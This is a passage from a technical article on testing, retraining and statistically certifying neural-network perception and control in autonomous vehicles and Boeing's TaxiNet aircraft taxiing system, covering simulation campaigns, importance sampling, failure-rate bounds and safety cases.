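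Engineers cannot detect this problem with collision tests alone. When Luo and colleagues left scenes without pedestrians out of the training data, the policy learned to brake indiscriminately, and its collision-free rate rose to 94.4 percent, which looked like their best result. When they included those scenes, the rate of unnecessary braking never exceeded 1.3 percent. Engineers therefore need to measure unnecessary braking and progress as well as collisions, using a test set where ordinary situations are about as common as they are on the road.

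### When retraining is the wrong remedy

Retraining cannot recover information that a sensor did not record. If low sun turns part of the camera image white, the image may be the same with and without a pedestrian, and a network that receives only this image must give the same output in both cases. The car needs a better camera or a second kind of sensor. Hardware can also wear out, and *Physical AI* (2026) warns that retraining a robot after every deviation can teach it to compensate for deteriorating hardware. The paper recommends testing any revised policy on the physical robot, including on tasks the robot could already do.

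Retraining the wrong component wastes effort. Seyam and colleagues found that DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 95.9 percent of its collisions, so they left the perception layers unchanged and retrained only the planning layers. If the planner is handwritten, as in most of the unsafe runs at GoMentum, engineers need to change its code.

Sometimes it is easier to make the controller tolerate perception errors. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Pant and colleagues (2021) did this for a simulated car that had to stop before traffic cones without being hit from behind. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones. While the estimate was above a threshold, the controller ignored it and slowed the car only to a moderate speed.

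The braking threshold was 25 m at first. In some runs, the network's distance estimate was below 25 m when the cones were much further away, so the car braked too early and the car behind hit it. The researchers used these counterexamples to model the network's errors and redesign the controller. After 40 counterexamples, the threshold was 16.5 m and the search found no more violations, although the network had not changed. In the researchers' experience, this approach needs far less data than improving the perception network.

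A faulty specification needs correcting before anyone retrains a network to meet it. For example, a car that must always stay 5 m from every other vehicle cannot drive down a street lined with parked cars, so retraining its network to meet that specification would teach it to stop.

Other failures call for a change to the operational design domain (ODD). If a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead, a car that reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling at √(2 × 8 × 5), or about 9 m/s, or less, no matter how well its network performs. The remedy is to lower the speed limit beside parked vehicles or not to operate on such streets. Unavoidable crashes are also poor training material. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) found that policies performed better after training on adversarial scenarios that had a solution than on scenarios generated without that restriction.

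## A complete pass through the loop on an aircraft taxiing system

Most of the experiments described so far covered one or two steps of the loop. In 2020, researchers from Boeing and the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses took an industrial system, TaxiNet, through all of them. Boeing developed this aircraft taxiing system as an experiment for a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

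TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. The handwritten controller steers using the neural network's estimates of the plane's offset from the centreline and its heading error, which is the angle between its heading and the line. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the rule for a version of the system that taxis at 5 m/s:

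steering angle = −0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error

Offset is in metres and the angles are in degrees. Suppose the network always estimates that the plane is 2 m further to the right than it is. The plane then settles 2 m to the left of the line, because the estimated offset there is zero and the controller makes no correction. This violates Boeing's requirement that the plane always stay within 1.5 m of the line.

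### The set-up

Boeing gave the Berkeley team the network without saying which images it was trained on, so the team did not know in advance where the gaps might be. After drawing their first conclusions, the researchers learned the training parameters, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, in case differences between the two groups' computers had affected the results. The findings were qualitatively the same, and the published figures come from this second round.

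A short Scenic program varied six features. VerifAI ran each resulting configuration for 30 seconds in the flight simulator X-Plane, with TaxiNet steering. X-Plane rendered the camera images and calculated the plane's motion.

| Feature | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting offset | Up to 8 m to either side of the centreline |
| Starting distance along the runway | 0–2,000 m |
| Starting heading | Up to 30 degrees to either side |
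| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | Six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | None in two thirds of runs; otherwise 25–100 percent, with suitable clouds |

Many runs started away from the line, so Fremont and colleagues used the weaker of their two requirements for the results below. The plane had to come within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end.

### Why the plane left the line

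In more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55 percent of the time. The plane left the runway in 9.1 percent of runs.

Robustness varied little with starting distance except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where it was typically around −30, meaning that the plane strayed more than 30 m from the centreline. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 m, and neither the centreline nor the edge markings were clearly visible in images from the crossing. Only 7.5 percent of starting positions were in this stretch, but they could account for most of the runs that left the runway.

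Results also depended on the time of day. Almost every late-morning run passed, while early-morning runs consistently failed. The researchers attributed these failures to dim light.

The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did much worse under a clear sky. Too much light could not explain the poor afternoon result, since the network did very well at noon. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the plane's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

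To test this explanation, they fixed the plane's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using Halton sampling to spread the times evenly. They ran the series once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. The strong afternoon fluctuations in performance disappeared without shadows. Comparing clear afternoons with cloudy ones could not have isolated the effect of shadows, because clouds also darken the whole picture. The researchers did not run a similar experiment for dim light or the crossing, so the evidence for those two explanations comes from the plots and images.

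All of these failures depended on the network's errors, since every counterexample passed once the controller received the true offset and heading.

### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues trained three new networks with the same training settings and number of images as the original. They drew the first network's images at random from the Scenic program they had used for testing, and the second network's images from the same program with Halton sampling. For the third, they changed the program to favour the area around the crossing and the start of the runway, where the second network was also weak.

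| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| General scenario, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| General scenario, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Emphasis on weak positions | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on the general scenario removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The training sets were the same size, so the improvement cannot have come from extra data.

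The difference between 82 and 83 percent could easily be due to chance. The drop in the share of planes leaving the runway, from 3.9 to 0.6 percent, is too large to be explained by which test runs the program happened to draw. However, the study describes only one network of each kind, so some of the advantage of Halton sampling may be luck.

The third network rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it typically strayed several metres from the line there. It did worse than the other two new networks over the rest of the runway. The distribution of its training images may explain why.

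| Distance along the runway | General scenario | Emphasis on weak positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% |

Because the total number of images was fixed, adding more images of weak positions left only a quarter as many for 400–1,200 m and for the last 400 m. The third network's higher score therefore depends on how often the test includes a crossing. On a runway without a crossing, the Halton network might be the better choice.

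The researchers chose these percentages by hand after looking at the plots, but a cross-entropy search found the weak positions automatically. After about 1,200 runs with the first retrained network, the search was drawing 79 percent of its starting positions from 1,400–1,600 m, 16 percent from 1,200–1,400 m and 5 percent from the first 200 m. An engineer could use a search like this when there are too many features to plot.

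Fremont and colleagues also tried improving the first retrained network by adding images instead of starting again. They enlarged its training and validation sets by 20 percent and trained it for 20 more passes through the data. Their appendix gives the results for three kinds of extra images.

| Extra images | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (the first retrained network) | 82% |
| More from the general scenario | 85% |
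| Failures found by the cross-entropy search | 82% |
| The runway crossing | 73% |

Neither targeted set did as well as the general images, which served as a control for the size of the training set. Adding the crossing images undid part of the earlier improvement. An excess of crossing images cannot fully explain this drop, because images from 1,350–1,550 m made up about a quarter of both this enlarged set and the set used to train the 86 percent network. Fremont and colleagues do not explain the drop. They concluded that adding data in this way worked no better than generating a larger training set from scratch.

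### How much the retraining achieved

Most of the improvement came from a better mix of training images. Drawing images from the general scenario raised the success rate by 27 points and required no diagnosis. Emphasising the weak positions, which depended on the earlier analysis, added three points to the Halton network's score. The analysis was still useful because it showed where to look for problems that remained after general retraining.

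The new networks also had an advantage in the tests because their training images came from the same Scenic program as the test runs, or a slightly altered version of it, with the same runway and simulator. The results show that a network of this kind can learn to handle much of what the program describes, but they provide no evidence about other airports, taxiing at night or images from a real camera.

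Fremont and colleagues made only one pass through the loop, so a second might have reduced the failure rate further or revealed new problems. They call the remaining 14 percent failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that was never meant for deployment. They suggest using more training images, trying a more complex network, and repeating the loop.

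### NASA's analysis of a similar system

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) studies a similar centreline tracker called ACT, which also has a wing camera, a neural network and a simple controller. The study also uses X-Plane. Its tool, SYSAI, fits a statistical model to the results so far and concentrates new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

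ACT's training images showed the runway at 9 am. ACT often succeeded between about 9 am and 1 pm. It succeeded less often earlier in the morning, when the images were darker, and very rarely after 1 pm, when part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway. A simple explanation is that images taken at 9 am would not have included the afternoon shadow. NASA counted a run as successful if the plane stayed within 40 feet (12 m) of the centreline, so ACT's failures were far more serious than straying 1.5 m.

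Because two studies found the same weakness, it is less likely to be a quirk of one network. But both used the same simulator, so their agreement does not show how either system would respond to real shadows.

NASA also simulated camera faults, which were not among the six features in the TaxiNet study. Wrong brightness or contrast settings could send the plane off the runway, usually to the left. A small black square representing dirt on the lens did little harm in most parts of the image, but caused large errors near the horizon and near the front wheel. One run failed because the aircraft had run out of fuel and never moved. The NASA team did not retrain the network.

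### Later work on TaxiNet

Later researchers have used the name TaxiNet for several different networks, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020. Much of this later work is about keeping the plane safe when the network is wrong.

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used VerifAI to build a monitor that decides during taxiing when to switch from the network to a safer controller. They ran 500 simulations with a looser limit of 2.5 m and trained a decision tree to predict violations a few time steps ahead from the weather, the time of day and the plane's starting position. The monitor raised alerts mostly on clear afternoons, when the shadow was visible.

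Even with this monitor, the plane often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet (about 300 m) from the runway's start, where a long band of black skid marks covered the centreline. After Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the monitor's inputs, it switched controllers in time. The 2020 study had originally varied a single tyre mark, but the researchers dropped that variable because it had almost no effect, so one mark was evidently a poor substitute for a long band. The safer controller in the 2021 experiment was a simple imitation of a human pilot, so the results do not show how well a real pilot would take over.

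Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, looked for unsafe starting points without simulating a full run from each one. They divided the plane's possible offsets, distances along the runway and headings into a 101 × 101 × 101 grid, about a million points. At each point, X-Plane generated the camera image, and the network and controller produced a steering response. From these responses, they calculated which starting points would lead off the runway. They then repeated the calculation with perfect estimates in place of the network's to see which failures were due to the network. Many of the failures due to the network occurred near the runway's edge with the plane facing outwards, when little of the runway was in the camera's view.

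A grid becomes impractical as the number of features grows. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) therefore trained a neural network to approximate the unsafe region for three times of day and two types of cloud. They used the failures they found to train a detector that triggers a backup controller and to retrain the original network.

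Katz and colleagues tried to prove that the plane would stay on the runway. They trained a generator, a network that produces a runway image for any offset and heading. Two extra inputs vary the image, for instance by showing more or less of a centreline dash. They divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the most extreme steering angles that any generated image could cause in each cell. They used these angles to work out every cell the plane could reach next. They proved that a plane starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading error below 10 degrees, would be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

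The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on images from 200 m of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. The guarantee may therefore not hold at a crossing or when a shadow falls across the line.

The calculation also adds error at every time step, because it allows for more movements than are possible. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced this error by analysing two steps together, and proved the taxiing system safe in cases where the earlier method had failed. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) built image models that matched X-Plane's runway images more closely than the 2021 generator did, but notes that no formal guarantee connects such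 a model to the camera it replaces.

Another approach replaces the camera and network with a table of error probabilities. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) counted how often the network confused one position with another on a set of labelled images, then used these rates to analyse the whole system. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) refined this analysis by using separate tables for bright and dark images. A single table implies that the light can change at every time step. In practice, a plane that starts in the dark usually stays in the dark, so its errors come in long runs.

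Attackers may also interfere with the network. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes an attack on a similar taxiing system in which small changes to the images made the plane leave the runway. From the same starting point, a filter that allowed for errors in the estimated position kept the plane on the runway and took about 0.03 seconds per step.

Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at a NASA site in California. Boeing (2025) reported that the pilots were largely hands-off and that engineers were still analysing the data. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, the system used machine learning, and the tests were part of a project with the European aviation regulator on requirements for safety-related AI. Neither account mentions TaxiNet or gives a failure rate.

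## Estimating how often the system fails

The 55 percent success rate of the original TaxiNet came from random draws, so it estimates how often the network succeeds in the situations that the Scenic program describes. The share of failures in a cross-entropy search does not estimate how often the network fails in those situations, because that share rises as the search gets better at finding failures.

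In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. At every time step, they added an error to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position.

| How they chose the errors | Runs | Runs with a collision |
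|---|---|---|
| At random from an assumed distribution | 2,000 | 0% |
| With adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| With a generative model, retrained repeatedly on the most dangerous errors | 300 | 3.1% |

Every row used the same planner and assumed distribution, but only the random runs give an estimate of how often the truck would crash under that distribution.

A search that finds no failures does not give a failure rate, because its runs are not independent draws from the scenario. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) also notes that falsification with tools such as VerifAI provides no probabilistic guarantee.

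### When no run fails

Suppose that every run is an independent random draw from the scenario and that the system fails with probability p. The chance that n runs all pass is then (1 − p)^n. An engineer who sees no failures wants to claim that p is at most some small value e. If p were in fact greater than e, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than (1 − e)^n. For confidence c, the engineer needs enough runs to bring this chance down to 1 − c:

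(1 − e)^n ≤ 1 − c, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − e)

For e = 0.001 and c = 0.95, the fraction is 2.9957 / 0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so the engineer needs 2,995 runs. At this confidence, n is close to 3/e whenever e is small. The table assumes half an hour per run on one machine, as in the steering study.

| Failure probability at most | Runs without a failure | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 6 days |
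| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 62 days |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 171 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion | 171,000 years |

A confidence of 95 percent means that a system with a failure probability above e would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95 percent chance of being below e. A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure probability is 1 in 10,000, it has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs.

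By the same formula, the 2,000 random runs of the truck planner support a collision probability of at most about 0.15 percent.

The runs have to be independent. If an engineer draws 300 configurations and runs each one ten times, the 3,000 runs may contain little more information than 300. If the simulator always repeats the same result, the 3,000 runs support only the claim that the failure probability is at most 1 percent, not 0.1 percent. Points from a Halton sequence are not independent either.

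Some methods need fewer runs because they make stronger assumptions. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume that a car that avoids a collision in one test case will very probably avoid one in similar cases. In *Part II* (2026), they applied the method at a 95 percent confidence level, and the driving software Autoware passed all 36 cases in which another car cut in. Without the assumption, 36 random runs with no failures would support a failure probability of at most 8 percent at that confidence level. The assumption is doubtful for software that can fail at one exact arrangement of cars, and the same researchers found a fault of that kind in Autoware.

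### When some runs fail

The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to cases where some runs fail. If k of n runs fail, the upper limit is the failure probability at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 1 − c.

Suppose two of 1,000 runs fail, an observed rate of 0.2 percent. If the true probability of failure were 0.63 percent, the chance of seeing two failures or fewer would be 5 percent, so the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 0.63 percent, about three times the observed rate. A two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit, splits the 5 percent between the two ends and here runs from 0.02 to 0.72 percent. The wide intervals for the GoMentum track tests, such as 24 to 91 percent for five unsafe runs out of eight, are two-sided.

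| Failures in 2,995 runs | Observed rate | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.57% |

An engineer who allows for one failure would need about 4,740 runs to support a limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. The engineer has to choose the number of runs beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will tend to stop at a lucky moment. ScenicProver, a tool that calculates these limits for systems tested with Scenic, therefore fixes the number in advance. In one experiment, Vin and colleagues simulated a drone flying along a wall in the wind. After eight hours of testing the whole system, they could conclude with 99.9 percent confidence that it succeeds at least 99.61 percent of the time. That conclusion requires at least 1,768 runs, even if none fail.

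### Importance sampling

Random sampling spends nearly all its runs on easy cases when failures are rare. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of configuration x in the scenario and q(x) its probability in the new distribution. The method has four steps:

1. Draw n configurations from q.
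2. Run each one and note whether the system fails.
3. Give each failure the weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Add up the weights and divide by n.

If q makes a configuration 500 times as likely as it should be, each failure in that configuration counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every configuration in which the system could fail.

Suppose a parked car pulls out dangerously close to the test car in one encounter out of 1,000. The test car hits it in half of these cases and never otherwise, so the true failure probability is 0.0005. An engineer runs 1,000 simulations and makes half of them close encounters. About 250 runs fail. Each failure is weighted by the real frequency of close encounters divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure probability is therefore 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, even though a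 quarter of the runs failed. Its standard error is about 5.5 percent of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 670,000 runs to be as precise.

Now suppose the car has a second weakness, unknown to the engineer. One percent of ordinary encounters happen in low sun, and the car fails in 20 percent of those. This raises the true failure probability by about 0.002, to 0.0025. To get even more failures, the engineer makes 99 percent of the 1,000 runs close encounters. Only ten ordinary encounters remain, so the chance that at least one of them produces a low-sun failure is about 2 percent.

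In 98 cases out of 100, the engineer therefore gets an estimate of about 0.0005, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent standard error of 3 percent. In the other cases, a single failure with a weight of 99.9 raises the estimate to about 0.1, 40 times the true value. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but the engineer makes only one estimate.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that importance sampling can severely underestimate the failure rate without any warning, even in a very simple problem. Suppose a system fails when a quantity with a standard normal distribution is above 4 or below −3. About 98 percent of failures are below −3. If an engineer knows only about the failures above 4 and centres the sampling distribution there, a value below −3 will come up about once in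 a trillion draws. The estimated failure probability settles near 0.00003 instead of 0.0014, and the usual check, which compares the spread of the results with their average, does not detect the error.

Keeping many ordinary runs in the mixture reduces the danger. If half the runs came from each group, the engineer in the parking example would see one low-sun failure on average, but would still have a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

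As a stricter remedy, Arief and colleagues train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. This gives an upper limit on the failure probability. The guarantee holds only if making the conditions more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. The original taxiing network would not meet this requirement for the time of day, because its performance fluctuated on clear afternoons as the plane's shadow moved.

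*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) points out that choosing q is also circular, since an engineer needs many failures to learn where they are. Subset simulation works toward failures in stages, each of which makes small changes to the most dangerous runs of the stage before. If a car comes within 3 m of another in 10 percent of runs, within 2 m in 10 percent of those, and hits it in 10 percent of those, the crash probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing in industry, already use similar techniques and see the large number of scenario parameters as a key limitation. Arief and colleagues warn that subset simulation and the cross-entropy method can both miss a group of failures without any sign of it.

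### Rare-event estimates for automated driving

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic. The simulation models the other drivers on recordings of real ones. At critical moments, a neural network raises the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, while all the others drive as usual. The weight of a run is a product over its time steps. Each factor is the natural probability of what the other vehicles did, divided by the probability of that behaviour in the simulation.

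Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train this network because almost every moment of driving is safe and contains no useful information. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data. In their basic highway experiment, this left about one time step in 450.

They counted how many tests it took until the 90 percent interval extended no more than 30 percent to either side of the estimate. With random sampling and a crash probability p, this means

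1.645 × √(p/n) ≤ 0.3p, which gives n ≥ 30/p

so random sampling needs about 30 crashes, however rare they are.

| Test | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
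| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The evidence is strongest for the first row. The trained traffic caused a crash in 0.32 percent of tests, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the result agreed with the rate Feng and colleagues had measured in 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic. The track results have no such check, because no one can drive a real car through 25 million tests. Each track result comes from fewer than 160 runs. Another version of the training, which collected its data with the network's current policy, underestimated the crash rate.

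In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), Yang, Bai and colleagues, including Feng, identified a flaw in the group's earlier method, which uses a simple model of a car as a stand-in to predict which moves will be dangerous. When the stand-in drove more cautiously than the car under test, the estimate did not converge to the true crash rate, because the tests rarely included some situations that the stand-in avoided but in which the car under test crashed. Mixing three stand-ins with equal weights corrected the estimates for all three cars tested, with a speed-up of 27 to 36 times. Adjusting the mixture to each car raised the speed-up to between 43 and 46 times. These gains are far smaller than those in the 2023 study, although the overtaking scenario was also different.

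In long runs, the importance weights are products of many factors and can vary enormously. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this by letting the sampling distribution depend on the current state of the run. Its estimates for four systems were more accurate than those from random sampling and existing importance sampling methods.

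In the largest recent application, Liu and colleagues ran the driving software Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with trained traffic. The simulations took 936 hours. The researchers estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of ten, the software would still crash far more often than human drivers.

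### What the estimate depends on

Testing a scenario gives the probability of failure once a given kind of encounter begins. To get a rate per mile, an engineer also needs to know how often the encounter happens. If a car fails in one of 1,000 encounters with vehicles pulling out, and meets one every 50 miles, it will fail this way about once every 50,000 miles. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator that Liu and colleagues used, argues that crash rates from predefined scenarios are unreliable because the scenarios do not occur at the same rate as in real traffic.

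The frequencies within a scenario matter too. Suppose a car fails in 0.1 percent of dry runs and 2 percent of rainy ones.

| Share of runs with rain | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% | 0.12% |
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% | 0.20% |
| 30% | 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% | 0.67% |

The car is the same in every row. A confidence interval does not cover uncertainty about the scenario's frequencies, because it assumes they are right. More runs would only narrow the interval around a failure rate that might apply to a different city. If an engineer reports the dry and rainy results separately, others can recalculate the overall failure rate for their own climate without new simulations. This works only for conditions that the tests included often enough, so it cannot provide a rate for snow.

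The frequency of rare behaviour by other drivers is the hardest to estimate. Liu and colleagues found that a traffic model learned from recordings may not produce crashes at a realistic rate, since recordings contain so few. They therefore made simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and adjusted the probabilities of these errors to match crash statistics. The simulated human drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the official data. This agreement shows that the adjustment worked, but it is not an independent test of the model. People may also behave differently around a self-driving car than around each other.

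In the truck study, Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution of sensor errors as large as a safety requirement would allow, rather than measuring real errors. A failure rate calculated from that distribution would describe a truck whose sensors only just met the requirement.

All these estimates apply to the simulated system, so differences between simulation and reality add error beyond the statistical uncertainty. In the Autoware tests, Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of other road users, so the estimated crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road but not the weather.

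An estimate also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. During the tests, Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after changing its path to avoid an entering car. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The crash rate applies to the software before that fix, and estimating the rate afterward would require more runs.

### After retraining

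A new version of a system can be worse in some respects than an old one, as the repeated retraining of SqueezeDet showed. Vin and colleagues point out that even a small change, such as fine-tuning, can invalidate all earlier analysis of a system. An engineer who has supported a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 for one version therefore has to run another 2,995 tests for the next. If each test takes half an hour, testing ten versions would take one machine about 20 months.

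Importance sampling needs fewer runs but adds a risk. If an engineer chose q by studying the old version's failures, the old version is serving as a stand-in for the new one. Retraining may have repaired those failures and caused others in scenarios that q rarely produces. The new version would then seem safer than it is, as the car did when Yang and colleagues used an overly cautious stand-in. The engineer should search the new version for failures before choosing q again, and keep a share of ordinary random runs.

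Using the same tests for every version creates a different problem. Suppose ten versions each fail in 5 percent of situations, though not the same ones, and an engineer tests them all on the same 200 configurations. A typical version fails ten times. The best of the ten will fail between five and six times on average, an apparent failure rate of 2.8 percent. If the engineer picks that version and reports that figure, the report will understate the true failure rate by nearly half, because the version was chosen for its low number of failures on these tests.

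A test without failures can lead to the same error. A version with a true failure probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. If ten such versions each take the test, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent.

The bias grows if engineers use the failed tests to decide what to train on next. The test set then has more and more influence on the training data, even if no test image is added to it.

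The simplest remedy is to choose a version with one set of tests and then estimate its failure rate with new ones. A company that tests on recorded driving has to collect and label more of it, whereas an engineer with a scenario program only has to draw new configurations and run more simulations, 2,995 of them for a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000. If the chosen version fails this test, the engineer cannot retrain it and test again at the same confidence, because that would be another attempt.

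If engineers want a valid result for every version, they can divide the permitted error among the versions. For ten versions and an overall confidence of 95 percent, each version needs a confidence of 99.5 percent. Each version must then complete 5,296 runs without a failure, for a total of nearly 53,000 runs.

Old configurations can still be used to check that earlier repairs work, but their results should not count towards the final failure rate. Testing on new configurations drawn from the same program cannot show whether a network has learned the simulator's quirks.

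## What a safety case can take from the loop

A failure rate from simulation describes a simulated system. To argue for putting a real system on a road or runway, a company needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case divides this broad claim into narrower ones, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence is sufficient.

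Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a fixed 4 km route. In outline, with made-up figures, its safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The shuttle is acceptably safe on its route at up to 30 km/h, in daylight and without snow | The four claims below |
| The scenario programs cover what happens on the route | Hazard analysis, crash reports, six months of recorded driving |
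| The shuttle violates its specification in at most 1 in 1,000 runs of each program | 2,995 random simulations per program, without a violation |
| A shuttle that passes in simulation also passes on the road | The same configurations run in simulation and on a track |
| If it gets dark or starts to snow, the shuttle stops in a safe place | Tests of how it detects light and weather |

The simulations directly support only the claim about 1 in 1,000 runs. If no program includes a child chasing a ball, that figure is still correct, but the shuttle may not be safe.

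If the shuttle meets 50 pedestrians a day, a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 allows a violation every 20 days. How bad that is depends on the specification, since a violation could be a collision or a gap of 0.9 m where the company wanted 1 m.

### What the loop can show

A single counterexample shows that a failure exists, no matter how rare the situation is. However, the failure has been shown only in simulation until someone reproduces it physically, as Fremont and colleagues did at GoMentum with both of their unsafe configurations.

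Random runs can show how often a system meets its specification, as long as the claim includes everything the result depends on. For example, a safety case could state that "version 4 of the software stays at least 1 m from pedestrians in at least 99.9 percent of runs drawn from version 7 of the crossing program in this simulator, with 95 percent confidence." The runs do not test the shorter claim that "the shuttle is 99.9 percent safe around pedestrians."

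Running two versions on the same program can show that a known failure became rarer. This comparison depends less on the simulator's accuracy, because an error that affects both versions equally may cancel out, but not if the new version learned the simulator's quirks during retraining. A rarer failure may still be too common. The retrained TaxiNet, for example, violated its requirement in 14 percent of runs.

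### What needs other evidence

| Claim | Why the loop cannot show it | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the real operational design domain (ODD) | Every test comes from the scenarios | Hazard analysis, crash data, and a search of recorded driving for situations that no program can produce |
| The simulator is accurate enough | Simulated runs contain no physical measurements | Physical runs of the same configurations, including many that pass in simulation |
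| The specification captures safety | A dangerous run that meets the specification counts as a pass | Traffic law, injury data, and people reviewing runs that passed |
| Unlisted hazards are rare | They never occur in the tests | Supervised driving in the real ODD, incident reports, and monitoring after launch |

Recorded driving can provide a rough estimate of how much is missing from a list of situations. Suppose an engineer sorts 10,000 recorded encounters into kinds, and 20 of these kinds occur only once. Deleting one encounter at random removes a kind from the archive only if that encounter was the only one of its kind, so the chance is 0.2 percent. The next encounter on the road is in much the same position as the deleted one, so the chance that it will be of a new kind is also about 0.2 percent. This is the Good-Turing estimate.

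At 200 encounters a day, the shuttle would meet a new kind of encounter every two or three days. Most of these would probably be harmless. The estimate assumes that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic and depends on how finely the engineer divides encounters into kinds.

A faulty specification can be hard to notice. A car can satisfy the rule "when a school bus extends its stop arm, the car eventually stops" by stopping and then driving past the bus while the arm is still out. Waymo's recall filing described cars that yielded and then moved off again. Running more simulations under this rule would not reveal the fault, because such behavior would still pass. The rule should require the car to stay stopped until the bus retracts the arm.

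### How ScenicProver combines evidence

ScenicProver, which calculates failure-rate limits for systems tested with Scenic, can also assemble a safety case from several kinds of evidence. Vin and colleagues' main example is an automatic emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 m behind the car ahead.

The engineer first divides the system into components with fixed inputs and outputs. A component can be readable code or a neural network that nobody can inspect. Each one gets an assume-guarantee contract of the form "if A holds, then G holds".

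| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
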